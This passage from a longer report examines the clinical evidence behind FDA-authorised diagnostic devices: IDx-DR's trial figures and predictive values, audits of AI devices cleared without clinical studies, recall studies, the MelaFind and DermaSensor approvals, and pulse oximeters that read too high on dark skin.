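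A nearly identical version of the software had achieved a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and his co-authors attribute the drop of ten points partly to the trial's better reference standard and partly to beginners taking the photographs. A reviewer who saw only the laboratory result would have expected the system to miss 3 cases in every 100, but in the trial it missed about 13. The missed cases were mostly milder ones. The system flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, and 16 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

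### The people who dropped out

The published accuracy figures cover 819 of the 900 people enrolled. Eight did not finish. Another 40 had no usable grading from the reading centre, and for 33 the system could not produce an answer because the images were too poor. (The FDA's summary gives these numbers as 40 and 33 in one place and 35 and 38 in another.)

When the researchers assumed the worst about the missing gradings, sensitivity fell to 80.7 per cent (interval 76.7 to 84.2), still above 75. Under the label, clinics should retest the 33 patients without an answer or refer them to a specialist. If each of them counts as a referral, the system referred 183 of 208 diseased patients (88 per cent) and correctly did not refer 556 of the 644 others (86 per cent). The poor images therefore lowered specificity somewhat but not sensitivity, provided clinics follow the label.

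Many of the people left out of the analysis had cataracts, which blur the photographs. Black participants made up 47 per cent of the 73 people who finished but whose results the researchers could not analyse, compared with 28 per cent of those they did analyse. The paper reports no significant difference by race between these groups. However, in a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 500.

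The trial gives only limited support to the claim of equal performance, because it could have missed quite a large difference in sensitivity between groups. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race, sex or ethnicity on sensitivity, and they argue that bias is unlikely because the detectors look for signs of disease that are the same in everyone. But if 28 per cent of the 198 patients with the disease were Black, that is only about 56 people, and a sensitivity measured on that many people is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

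### What a flag means in the clinic

In the trial, 173 of the 238 people whom the system flagged had the disease, a positive predictive value of 72.7 per cent. That figure reflects the enriched sample, in which about 24 per cent had more than mild retinopathy. Among the 500 analysed patients who joined without enrichment, 97 had it, or 19.4 per cent. That is a better estimate for a clinic that starts screening patients with no earlier diagnosis. With the corrected sensitivity and specificity, 1,000 such patients would give these results:

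| Share with the disease | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.4% | 169 | 75 | 69% | 25 |
| 10% | 87 | 84 | 51% | 13 |
| 5% | 44 | 88 | 33% | 6 |

A clinic that screens the same patients every year will move down the table, because patients who are correctly flagged in the first round are diagnosed and leave the group. Of the 756 patients in the top row who tested negative, about 3 per cent still have the disease, and new cases will add to them. In later years, more than half of the flags may therefore be wrong even though the system has not changed.

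False positives do little harm, because the patient only has to visit an eye specialist, which guidelines recommend once a year anyway. Missed cases are more serious, but the FDA's reviewers accepted the risk, partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings may find it, and partly because patients should still see an eye specialist every year.

Both reasons are weaker than they look. IDx-DR exists because many patients do not see a specialist every year. In the company's own repeatability study, operators put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, and the system gave 23 of them the same answer every time. Such consistency is desirable, but it suggests that a patient whom the system misses today would probably get the same wrong answer next week. The next screening helps mainly if the disease has become more visible by then.

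Still, many of these patients would otherwise not have been examined. Ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly also missed cases, finding only 33, 34 and 73 per cent of them in earlier studies that used the same grading scale.

### How a De Novo decision sets the standard for later devices

The FDA granted the De Novo request on 11 April 2018, three months after IDx filed it, and created a new device type called "retinal diagnostic software". The special controls for this type require clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, "under anticipated conditions of use". The maker must also measure how results vary between operators and cameras, provide a training programme and test whether the training works. Neither Article 36 nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions requires anything so specific. But the controls set no minimum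 sensitivity, so the FDA still has to judge whether a device's sensitivity is high enough.

BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted that the decision also made IDx-DR available as a predicate. In 2020, Eyenuk obtained 510(k) clearance for a competing system, EyeArt, by comparing it with IDx-DR. Eyenuk had also run its own prospective trial, which it started before any predicate existed. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *EyeArt*, the analysis covered 655 of the 942 people who consented, after Eyenuk removed groups such as patients from retina clinics and those with a recorded history of retinopathy, to match the intended users. Sensitivity for more than mild disease ranged from 92.9 to 100 per cent across the groups in the trial, and specificity from 85.2 to 92.0 per cent.

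A 510(k) for retinal software can involve serious evidence, because the special controls apply to every later device of the type. AEYE-DS, another system for the same disease, has also gone through three prospective trials with more than 1,200 patients in total, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026).

Modified versions of the same product can be cleared with less new evidence. IDx later obtained clearance for an updated IDx-DR without a new trial. According to Innolitics, it told the FDA that the modifications did not affect clinical performance and referred back to the 2017 results. This is reasonable if the modifications were minor. The company did run a new study for a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and captures less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved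 autonomous AI system* describes that study, which took place at eight practices in 2023.

Comparison with a predicate works less well where the special controls do not require clinical data, and small losses can then add up. If the FDA accepted five successive devices as equivalent, each two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, sensitivity would fall from 87 to 77 per cent. The predicate may also not use AI. In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues cite a study in which up to a third of the predicates for AI devices did not use AI.

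### Missing studies and unpublished studies

Few AI devices have public evidence as good as IDx-DR's. Siontis and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's public documents on all 903 AI devices listed up to August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 of them, or 56 per cent (reported by Hayes, 2025, in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*). For almost a quarter of the devices, the maker stated that it had done no such study, and for almost 20 per cent the documents did not make clear whether there had been one. The most common study design (38 per cent) was retrospective, with researchers running the software on stored images or records instead of on new patients.

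The makers' statements indicate that about a quarter of the devices were never tested on patients. Critics often add the unclear fifth and conclude that nearly half were never tested, but that fifth may include some good trials. Siontis and colleagues searched only the FDA's website, and they acknowledge that companies may have given the agency material that it did not publish. The FDA maintains that every device on its list had a "focused review" of safety and effectiveness, which included whether the study participants were diverse enough, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. Outsiders cannot check that claim when the public summary leaves the study out.

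A missing clinical study also matters more for some products than for others. Laboratory tests with known objects may be enough for software that sharpens a scan, but software that tells a doctor whether a patient has a disease makes a classification claim, which is unsubstantiated without data from patients.

Even when a study exists, the summary often omits details needed to judge it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 691 devices, six of which had a randomised trial. Only 47 per cent of the summaries gave a sample size, and the median was 300. If a tenth of 300 patients have the disease, the sensitivity estimate is based on 30 people, and a result of 90 per cent is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. Only 31 of the 691 summaries described the participants' demographic characteristics,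 so for nearly all of these devices the public documents could not support a claim of equal performance across demographic groups.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues searched for registered trials and publications on every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results, twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had data on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Manufacturers ran 94 per cent of the trials, according to epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), which also notes that the count misses any validation companies did not disclose.

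The paper's title is therefore too strong, because tests may have been done that the researchers could not find. Loganathan and colleagues instead looked for any reference to prospective validation in the FDA's summaries. They put the share at "fewer than 20%", which is still low but could be several times higher than 34 in 1,357. Patient outcomes are also a very demanding standard. Even the IDx-DR trial would not meet it, because it measured whether the system classified patients correctly, not whether they kept their sight. Accuracy is the right measure for a claim about classification, but a company that advertises a reduction in blindness also needs an outcome trial.

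### What recalls can tell

A device recall in the United States can mean removing the product from the market or correcting it, such as with a software update or a new label, while it stays in use. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recall events, and 43 per cent of those events came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general.

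These figures count events, and one faulty product can account for many of them. The record looks better when counted by device. The study estimates that 96.6 per cent of devices had no recall in their first year and 91.8 per cent had none in their first five years. About 32 of the 950 devices therefore had a recall in the first year.

Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors. This category comes closest to a false classification claim, but a faulty sensor or an ordinary software bug can also cause a wrong measurement. The remaining events included delays, loss of function and physical hazards. A recall shows that something was wrong with a product, but someone would have to read the individual notice to find out whether the classifier was at fault.

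Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (interval 1.6 to 4.7), and that devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. They suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early. But these companies may also sell more units and have larger departments for finding and reporting faults, in which case more recalls would partly reflect better monitoring.

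A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser, Caiani and others, 2026), gives weaker support for the link between missing evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices from authorisation, and manufacturers recalled 43 of them after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are compatible with a much higher rate, no difference or a slightly lower rate. The paper's conclusion that missing information "was associated with a higher chance of recall" is stronger than this result supports.

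The two recall studies are not independent either. The 903 devices are the ones Siontis and colleagues had already audited, and most of them must also be among the 950. Together, the studies make it plausible that poorly documented devices fail more often, but they do not prove it.

The absence of a recall is even weaker evidence of safety for a classifier, because its errors are hard to notice. If a clinic screens 200 patients a year with IDx-DR and 39 of them have the disease, it will miss about 5 of those at a sensitivity of 87 per cent and about 8 at 80 per cent. Nobody examines the patients with negative results, so nobody counts the misses, and even if somebody did, the difference between 5 and 8 in one clinic could easily be chance. Unlike a broken pump, a drop in sensitivity may never be reported unless somebody regularly sends a sample of negative cases to a specialist.

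### Changing the model after clearance

Device regulation is designed for products that stay much the same after review. A maker that changes a device in a way that could affect its safety or effectiveness generally has to file a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement. This requirement does not suit software that developers want to retrain every few months.

In 2019 the FDA proposed a solution, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The plan describes which modifications the maker intends to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of the original application, the maker can later make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the guidance's recommendations are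 not binding.

IDx-DR already had a simpler protocol in 2018, which set out how large a change in the device's specifications would require IDx to file a new 510(k). Reviewers of autonomous weapons must also decide when a changed system needs another review, and Buchan and Copeland disagree about whether to review again after material changes or continuously. The American plans avoid much of that argument by requiring the maker and the regulator to agree beforehand on which changes are acceptable.

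Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company itself tests each new version and decides whether it passed. Suppose the pass mark is 85 per cent sensitivity on a test set of 200 patients with the disease. A version with a true sensitivity of 80 per cent would pass about 4 per cent of the time. But if the company trained ten such versions and tested each on 200 new patients with the disease, there would be about a 36 per cent chance that at least one passed. If it tested every version on the same patients instead, its developers would gradually fit the model to that test set. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts and require new data for the final test.

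### The case for 510(k)

The best argument for the 510(k) route is that delay also harms patients, who cannot benefit from a useful device while it spends three more years in trials. Small companies may not be able to pay for the trials at all. Most AI devices are in the moderate-risk class, and many only assist a doctor who still looks at the image. Makers must report injuries and malfunctions, and they can correct software quickly. The recall figures fit this view fairly well, since more than nine in ten devices had no recall in five years. Some people want to exempt several types of radiology AI from premarket notification altogether, which the FDA has considered.

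Critics reply that checks after clearance work only if somebody measures performance, which nobody is required to do for most classifiers. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests that there was no settled method. Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment. Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective tests or issue clearances that lapse if the maker does not produce confirming data. Clearances that can lapse would preserve most of the speed of clearance.

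The low-risk argument is convincing for software that sharpens a scan or measures a bone. It is much less convincing for a system like IDx-DR, because a patient who gets a negative result might not have their eyes checked again that year. Prospective evidence also does not always take long to collect. IDx enrolled its 900 patients in seven months, and the FDA decided three months after receiving the application. Retinopathy suits a fast trial because it is common among people with diabetes and readers can grade it on the same day. A trial of software that predicts a rare cancer years ahead would take far longer.

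The FDA's evidence demands for AI devices had changed little by the autumn of 2026. The agency issued a draft guidance in January 2025 on what applications for AI devices should contain. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finalizing it among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI. In August it published a discussion paper on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

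The FDA has changed its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports doctors' decisions, taking what the Congressional Research Service calls a "somewhat deregulatory approach". If a program falls outside the legal definition of a device, its maker can sell it without any of the three reviews.

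## MelaFind and the disputed claim to detect melanoma

MELA Sciences, a company in Irvington, New York, built MelaFind to help dermatologists decide which moles to biopsy (cut out and send to a laboratory) to check for melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread and kill. In 2011 the FDA approved the device through premarket approval (PMA), the agency's most demanding route to market, even though MelaFind had flagged nine in ten of the moles in its main trial.

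The operator wets the mole with alcohol, places a hand-held imager on it and holds still for two or three seconds. The imager takes ten pictures at different wavelengths, from blue light to near infrared. Software then finds the edge of the mole, measures how disorganised its structure is, and reports "positive" or "negative". If the result is positive, the dermatologist should consider a biopsy.

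### Nine moles in ten

*The Performance of MelaFind* (Monheit and colleagues, 2011) reports the pivotal study, which MELA Sciences sponsored. The trial was good in several respects. Between January 2007 and July 2008, dermatologists at seven American sites enrolled 1,383 patients with 1,831 moles and other pigmented lesions. They removed every lesion, and at least two pathologists examined the tissue without knowing the device's result or the dermatologist's assessment. Of the 1,632 lesions left after exclusions, 127 were melanomas, nearly all at an early and curable stage, and 48 were other high-grade lesions that doctors also want to remove.

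The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2011) gives the results for these 175 serious lesions and the 1,457 others. The last two rows of the table show what two rules that ignore the mole entirely would achieve:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Serious lesions among the flagged | Serious lesions among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MelaFind | 98.3% (172 of 175) | 10.8% (157 of 1,457) | 11.7% | 1.9% |
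| Study dermatologists | 98.9% (173 of 175) | 5.6% (82 of 1,457) | 11.2% | 2.4% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0% | 10.7% | – |
| Flag nine in ten at random | 90% | 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

MelaFind's sensitivity of 98 per cent does not by itself show that it can tell serious lesions from harmless ones, because a device that flagged every lesion would reach 100 per cent. A positive result raised the chance that a lesion was serious only from 10.7 to 11.7 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so it told a dermatologist who had already decided to remove the mole almost nothing new.

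Negative results were more informative. The device missed three serious lesions, whereas it would have missed about 17 if it had flagged the same number of lesions at random. But it gave a negative result for only one lesion in ten. The trial therefore supports the modest claim that MelaFind can pick out a few of the moles that dermatologists would otherwise remove needlessly. It is weak evidence that the device can tell melanomas from harmless moles.

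### Moles that dermatologists had already chosen

The way the trial recruited lesions mostly explains why the dermatologists look even worse than the machine at recognising harmless moles in the second row of the table. A lesion could enter only if the dermatologist had decided to remove it or to look at it again in three months, and nobody enrolled any of the second group. The trial therefore excluded the many moles that dermatologists had rightly left alone. It also counted a lesion as "flagged" if the dermatologist put the chance of melanoma above zero. The 82 harmless lesions the dermatologists got right were mostly removed for other reasons, such as the patient's worry or appearance.

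The FDA warned under its tables that these figures were not true sensitivities and specificities, because they left out lesions not selected for biopsy. Only one of the 1,632 lesions was a mole that the dermatologist did not consider atypical, so the study provides no real evidence about ordinary moles. If the specificity stayed at 10.8 per cent, a doctor who used MelaFind on 1,000 ordinary-looking lesions, one of them a melanoma, would get about 890 positive results. The device might do better on plainly harmless moles, but the trial did not test that.

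The analysis also left out 162 lesions, 27 of them melanomas, that the device could not properly assess because of hair, bubbles, failed images and similar problems. Counting those melanomas as missed lowers MelaFind's sensitivity for melanoma from 98 to about 81 per cent. Among the lesions with no reading at all, 18.7 per cent were serious, a higher proportion than among lesions with a positive reading.

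MELA Sciences also compared the device with doctors who looked at photographs. In the larger of these studies, 110 dermatologists judged 130 lesions from the trial, half of them melanomas. On average they chose to biopsy 72 per cent of the melanomas, while MelaFind had flagged 97 per cent. MDedge reported a smaller comparison, in which dermatologists identified 78 per cent of the melanomas, under the headline *MelaFind Device Surpassed Dermatologists in Identifying Melanoma*.

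But the 110 dermatologists had a specificity of 51 per cent, against 9 per cent for MelaFind. The four with a sensitivity of at least 95 per cent had an average specificity of 10 per cent, so they did about as well as the device by recommending a biopsy for almost every lesion.

### A divided panel

The FDA gave the device expedited review in 2006 because melanoma is life-threatening. According to Life Extension Magazine (2011), which firmly supported the company, the company's chief executive, Joseph Gulfo, spent a year on the trial design and met with the agency three times to settle it. The company applied for approval in June 2009. In 2010 the FDA sent it a letter refusing approval, and the company contested the refusal, including through a formal petition to the agency.

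The company had a reasonable complaint. The trial met both endpoints listed under the heading "Protocol Agreement" in the company's investor slides, published under its later name, STRATA Skin Sciences. These were a sensitivity for melanoma of at least 95 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, and a higher specificity than the study dermatologists achieved.

Both endpoints were poor. A device that flagged every lesion would have met the first. The second required only a higher specificity than the dermatologists', which the recruitment rules had pushed close to zero. MelaFind barely met the first endpoint. It detected 112 of the 114 melanomas that counted, which put the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity at 95.1 per cent by the company's one-sided method and 94.1 per cent by the FDA's two-sided one. If it had missed one more melanoma, it would have failed by either method.

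On 18 November 2010 an advisory panel of outside experts voted 10–6 that MelaFind was safe. It voted 8–6, with two abstentions, that the device was effective, and 8–7, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks (FDAnews, *Despite FDA Concerns, Panel Backs Mela Sciences’ Device*, 2010).

The FDA's summary records the panel's concerns but not which members held them. The proposed label allowed any physician to use the device, although only board-certified dermatologists had used it in the trial, and untrained users might choose the wrong moles. A negative result might persuade a doctor to leave a suspicious mole in place. Users would also need advice about the unreadable lesions, because many of these were melanomas. In favour of approval, the device had met its agreed endpoints, had not directly injured anyone and had flagged nearly all the early melanomas it could read. A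 panel member who cared most about missed cancers could reasonably vote yes, since a needless biopsy is a small harm compared with an untreated melanoma.

### A smaller claim

The FDA approved MelaFind on 1 November 2011, after the company narrowed the intended use. Only dermatologists who had completed a training programme could use it, and only when they wanted more information before deciding on a biopsy. They could use it on atypical moles with at least one sign of melanoma, but not on moles they already thought were likely to be melanoma. The approved use excluded palms, soles, nails and several other sites, and users were to carefully re-examine any lesion the device could not read.

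Some of this was sound. Restricting the device to dermatologists limited its use to the profession that had tested it. A weapons reviewer might similarly allow a vehicle to fire only in the weather in which it had worked.

After a negative reading, however, the dermatologist was to base the decision on "the remainder of the entire clinical context", which nearly amounts to an instruction to ignore the reading. The FDA treated this as an answer to the fear that a negative result would stop a necessary biopsy. But only negative results carried much information, because nearly all moles tested positive. A dermatologist who followed the label would still biopsy the positives and would decide about the rest as if the device had not been there. Relying on the negatives would avoid some biopsies but run the risk that had worried the panel. The narrower use made MelaFind look safer by assuming that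 it would have little influence on decisions, although influencing them was the reason to buy it.

As a condition of approval, the FDA required the company to collect the missing evidence afterward. The company had to study whether dermatologists in ordinary practice found more melanomas with MelaFind than without it, and whether their false positives rose much. To succeed, it had to show that the device raised their sensitivity by more than a tenth. It also had to follow patients whose moles were not removed for two years, which would have revealed some of the missed cancers. According to an FDA briefing paper (2022), the study ended early, in 2016, because the company had changed the device's software and firmware. The FDA accepted a reader study in support of the modified version.

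MelaFind also failed commercially. Before the FDA approved it, Darrell Rigel, a dermatology professor at New York University, told Life Extension Magazine that colleagues' first question on hearing about it was when they could get it. *Learnings from the First AI-enabled Skin Cancer Device* says the device was later discontinued because of its low specificity, which led to needless biopsies, as well as its narrow uses, poor fit with clinic routines and limited insurance coverage. *Multispectral Imaging for Skin Diseases Assessment*, a 2023 review, also found that false positives had made clinical use unsustainable, but said the device's high sensitivity might still be worthwhile for patients with many abnormal moles.

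### DermaSensor in primary care

In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor through the De Novo route for use by physicians who are not dermatologists, a group it had not allowed to use MelaFind. The device shines white light into a lesion through a fine probe and analyses the light that scatters back. It then displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and adds a score from 1 to 10 to the second result.

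The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, describes a trial at 22 primary care sites in the United States and Australia. The 30 doctors enrolled 1,005 people with 1,579 suspicious lesions and biopsied every lesion. Of the lesions, 224 were melanomas, severely abnormal moles or one of two skin cancers more common than melanoma. DermaSensor had a sensitivity of 95.5 per cent and a specificity of 20.7 per cent. Without the device, the doctors had a sensitivity of 83.0 per cent and a specificity of 54.2 per cent.

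One of the trial's two main endpoints was that the device's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100 per cent. Flagging at random gives 100 regardless of the share flagged, so the endpoint tests only whether the device is better than chance. DermaSensor scored 116 and the unaided doctors 137. That comparison is a little harsh on the device, because it is set to miss very little. The FDA estimates that the doctors' specificity would have dropped to 9 per cent if they had referred enough patients to match the device's sensitivity.

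Unlike MelaFind, DermaSensor also came with evidence about what doctors do after seeing its result. In one study, 108 primary care doctors judged images of lesions with and without the device's output. With it, their sensitivity rose from 82.0 to 91.4 per cent and their specificity fell from 44.2 to 32.4 per cent.

The results are weaker for melanoma, the most dangerous of the three cancers. The device flagged 24 of 29 melanomas, or 83 per cent. Including severely abnormal moles raises the figure to 42 of 48, or 87.5 per cent. Also excluding patients under 40, for whom the device is not authorised, raises it to 37 of 41, or 90.2 per cent. Whatever the reason for the age limit, it raised the headline melanoma figure above 90 per cent by excluding seven lesions, two of which the device had missed.

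In a repeatability study, only 46 per cent of MelaFind's negative results were negative again on a second scan. The eye-screening system IDx-DR was far more consistent.

### Twelve melanomas in darker skin

Only 18 of the 1,005 participants in DermaSensor's trial had the darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts people by how their skin burns and tans. (Dark skin was even rarer in MelaFind's trial, where nine of 1,831 lesions came from people with the two darkest types.) Participants with types IV to VI had 12 melanomas or severely abnormal moles. DermaSensor flagged ten of them and the doctors flagged eight. The FDA's reviewers called this "suggestive of a margin of safety", but ten out of twelve is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 52 to 98 per cent.

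DermaSensor's *Clinical Evidence Behind the First FDA Cleared AI-Enabled Device* nevertheless advertises similar sensitivity and specificity across skin types. For all three cancers combined, CancerNetwork (2024) gives sensitivities of 96 per cent in skin types I to III and 92 per cent in types IV to VI. The second figure comes from 48 cancers, few of them melanomas, so the true value could be as low as 80 per cent.

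The FDA again responded through the label, advising doctors to base referrals for patients with skin types IV to VI and a suspicious pigmented lesion mainly on their own concern. This advice accurately reflects the limited data, but it means these patients benefit less from the device.

The Hospitalist reported that the agency also required more testing after launch, including in groups that had contributed few melanomas to the earlier trials. The resulting study began in October 2024 and is meant to include 396 people aged 40 or over with a lesion that might be melanoma. It was still recruiting in May 2026 and had posted no results, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*. BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* gives April 2027 as the expected date for the main data, more than three years after authorisation.

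The study has two sites, in coastal North Carolina and Florida, and its entry criteria set no quota for skin type. If one participant in ten has a melanoma, and a quarter of those melanomas are in darker skin, as in the first trial, the study will add about ten cases to the existing twelve. According to the FDA's record of a 2022 meeting, members of an FDA panel worried that companies might lose the motivation to collect such data once their product was on sale.

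### "Additional information"

That panel also discussed whether to move MelaFind and Nevisense, a similar device that measures electrical resistance in the skin, out of the high-risk class. Most members thought the FDA needed more information about how such devices perform in real use. The FDA reclassified the devices anyway in March 2026, in the Federal Register order *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), so new devices of this type can now use the 510(k) route. It replied to the panel that it had enough information, "particularly as the intended use of the devices is limited to adjunctive use", meaning that a doctor trained in skin cancer makes the diagnosis and the device only adds information.

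The narrow use was a reason to approve MelaFind in 2011 despite its weak results, and fifteen years later it was a reason to ask for less evidence from its successors. But whether a device is harmless as an adjunct depends on how doctors react to it, which someone has to measure. In one of DermaSensor's reader studies, the device helped doctors on balance. Seeing its output led them to correct a missed referral 248 times, but its errors also led them to drop a correct referral 49 times.

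The new rules address part of this. Makers must show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it, and must report results by skin type and other risk factors. They must also collect data after launch, unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is enough. For the most dangerous lesions, the device must have a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent, or the maker must give a clinical reason for falling short. The rules set no minimum for specificity and only require the maker to justify it.

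## Pulse oximeters and the claim of equal accuracy across skin tones

DermaSensor's maker advertises similar accuracy across skin types. Makers of pulse oximeters long implied the same about their devices, which usually clip to a fingertip and estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The manuals typically gave one accuracy figure, and doctors and nurses assumed for decades that it held for every patient.

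### Two colours of light

Oxygen saturation is the share of haemoglobin (the protein that makes blood red) that is carrying oxygen. Healthy people usually have a saturation above 95 per cent. Measuring it directly means drawing blood from an artery and putting it through a laboratory analyser. An oximeter instead shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs more infrared light and less red light when it is carrying oxygen.

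Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so the light that reaches the detector pulses slightly. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then compares the two results:

$$R = \frac{AC_{\text{red}}/DC_{\text{red}}}{AC_{\text{infrared}}/DC_{\text{infrared}}}$$

A high $R$ means low blood oxygen. The device converts $R$ into a percentage using a calibration curve. The manufacturer produces this curve by lowering healthy volunteers' blood oxygen and comparing $R$ with the oxygen levels measured in their blood samples.

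The effect of skin colour on $R$ does not cancel out completely. If the pigment melanin simply blocked half the red light, it would halve both $AC_{\text{red}}$ and $DC_{\text{red}}$, and $R$ would stay the same. The remaining effect probably arises in part because a red lamp emits a narrow band of wavelengths and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones. The light that gets through dark skin then has a slightly longer average wavelength, which oxygen-poor haemoglobin absorbs less, so $R$ comes out too low and the oxygen reading too high. A calibration curve based mostly on light-skinned volunteers does not correct this error, which is dangerous because a patient short of oxygen appears to be fine.

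### Ten volunteers, two with dark skin

Most oximeters reach the American market through the 510(k) route, by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. FDA's non-binding guidance, *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), recommends that makers test the device on at least ten healthy adults, gradually lowering the oxygen in the air they breathe and comparing the device's readings with blood drawn from an artery. The test should produce at least 200 pairs of readings, at saturations from 70 to 100 per cent. At least two volunteers, or 15 per cent of the group if that is more, should be "darkly pigmented", a term the guidance does not define.

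The pass mark applies to the whole group's root-mean-square error, which combines the average error (the bias) with the scatter around it:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{scatter}^2}$$

For an ordinary finger clip, the guidance gives a typical error limit of 3 percentage points. In a 2023 discussion paper, the FDA said recently cleared devices achieve 2 to 3 points, which means about two-thirds of test readings were within 2 to 3 points of the blood result and about 95 per cent were within 4 to 6.

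Many makers may not have followed even the advice to include two dark-skinned people. An analysis led by Johns Hopkins researchers, reported in Sleep Review, searched FDA clearance summaries from 1996 to 2024 for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25 per cent of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1 per cent before the guidance. Some makers may have tested dark-skinned volunteers without mentioning it in the summary, but then buyers could not know.

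### What two people can show

Suppose an oximeter reads far too high on one in five dark-skinned people. A trial with two dark-skinned volunteers would have a 64 per cent chance ($0.8^2$) of including nobody affected, and so of missing the problem. With 38 dark-skinned volunteers, that chance would be about 1 in 5,000.

A smaller error that affects everyone with dark skin is also hard to detect. Suppose the device reads two points higher on dark skin on average, and that readings vary between people with the same skin tone with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, because of factors such as finger shape and blood flow. If the maker compares two dark-skinned people with eight light-skinned ones, the estimated difference is uncertain by about 2.7 points either way, and a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about one time in three. Taking 20 readings from each person gives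 200 data points but hardly helps, because all the readings from dark skin still come from the same two people.

The pooled pass mark can also hide a large error. Imagine that the device has no bias and a scatter of 2 points on eight light-skinned volunteers, and that it reads 5 points too high with the same scatter on two dark-skinned ones. The error is 2.0 in the first group and 5.4 in the second, but for all ten together it is

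$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 2^2 + 0.2 \times (5^2 + 2^2)} = \sqrt{9} = 3.0$$

The device passes, although a dark-skinned patient with a true saturation of 87 per cent would typically get a reading of 92. Recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers would not fix this unless the maker also had to report the groups separately. Without that requirement, the device could still pass with an error of 3.7 in dark-skinned volunteers, even if they made up half the total.

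An FDA reviewer would probably notice a five-point bias, because the 2013 guidance also calls for plots of each volunteer's errors. A two-point bias would be much easier to overlook, because in the same example it would raise the pooled error only from 2.0 to 2.2, and the guidance sets no limit on the difference between groups.

### Low oxygen that the device missed

Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to an article by Michael Lipnick and colleagues summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2005, eight years before the FDA settled on two volunteers, a laboratory study by Philip Bickler and colleagues found that some oximeters read too high in healthy dark-skinned volunteers with low oxygen. According to *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters*, this line of research found the error in common devices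 made by Nellcor, Novametrix and Nonin.

The issue got wide attention only in December 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study of hospital records. They took cases in which a patient had an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test within ten minutes of each other. They then looked at readings of 92 to 96 per cent, which would reassure most doctors, and counted how often the blood test showed a saturation below 88 per cent:

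| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, on extra oxygen, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

In both sets of records, a reassuring reading was wrong about three times as often for Black patients. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of patients' circulation made almost no difference.

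The study has clear limits. It used the race recorded by hospitals, which is only a rough guide to skin tone. Doctors order arterial blood tests for patients they are worried about, so the percentages do not apply to patients in general. The records also combined devices from different makers.

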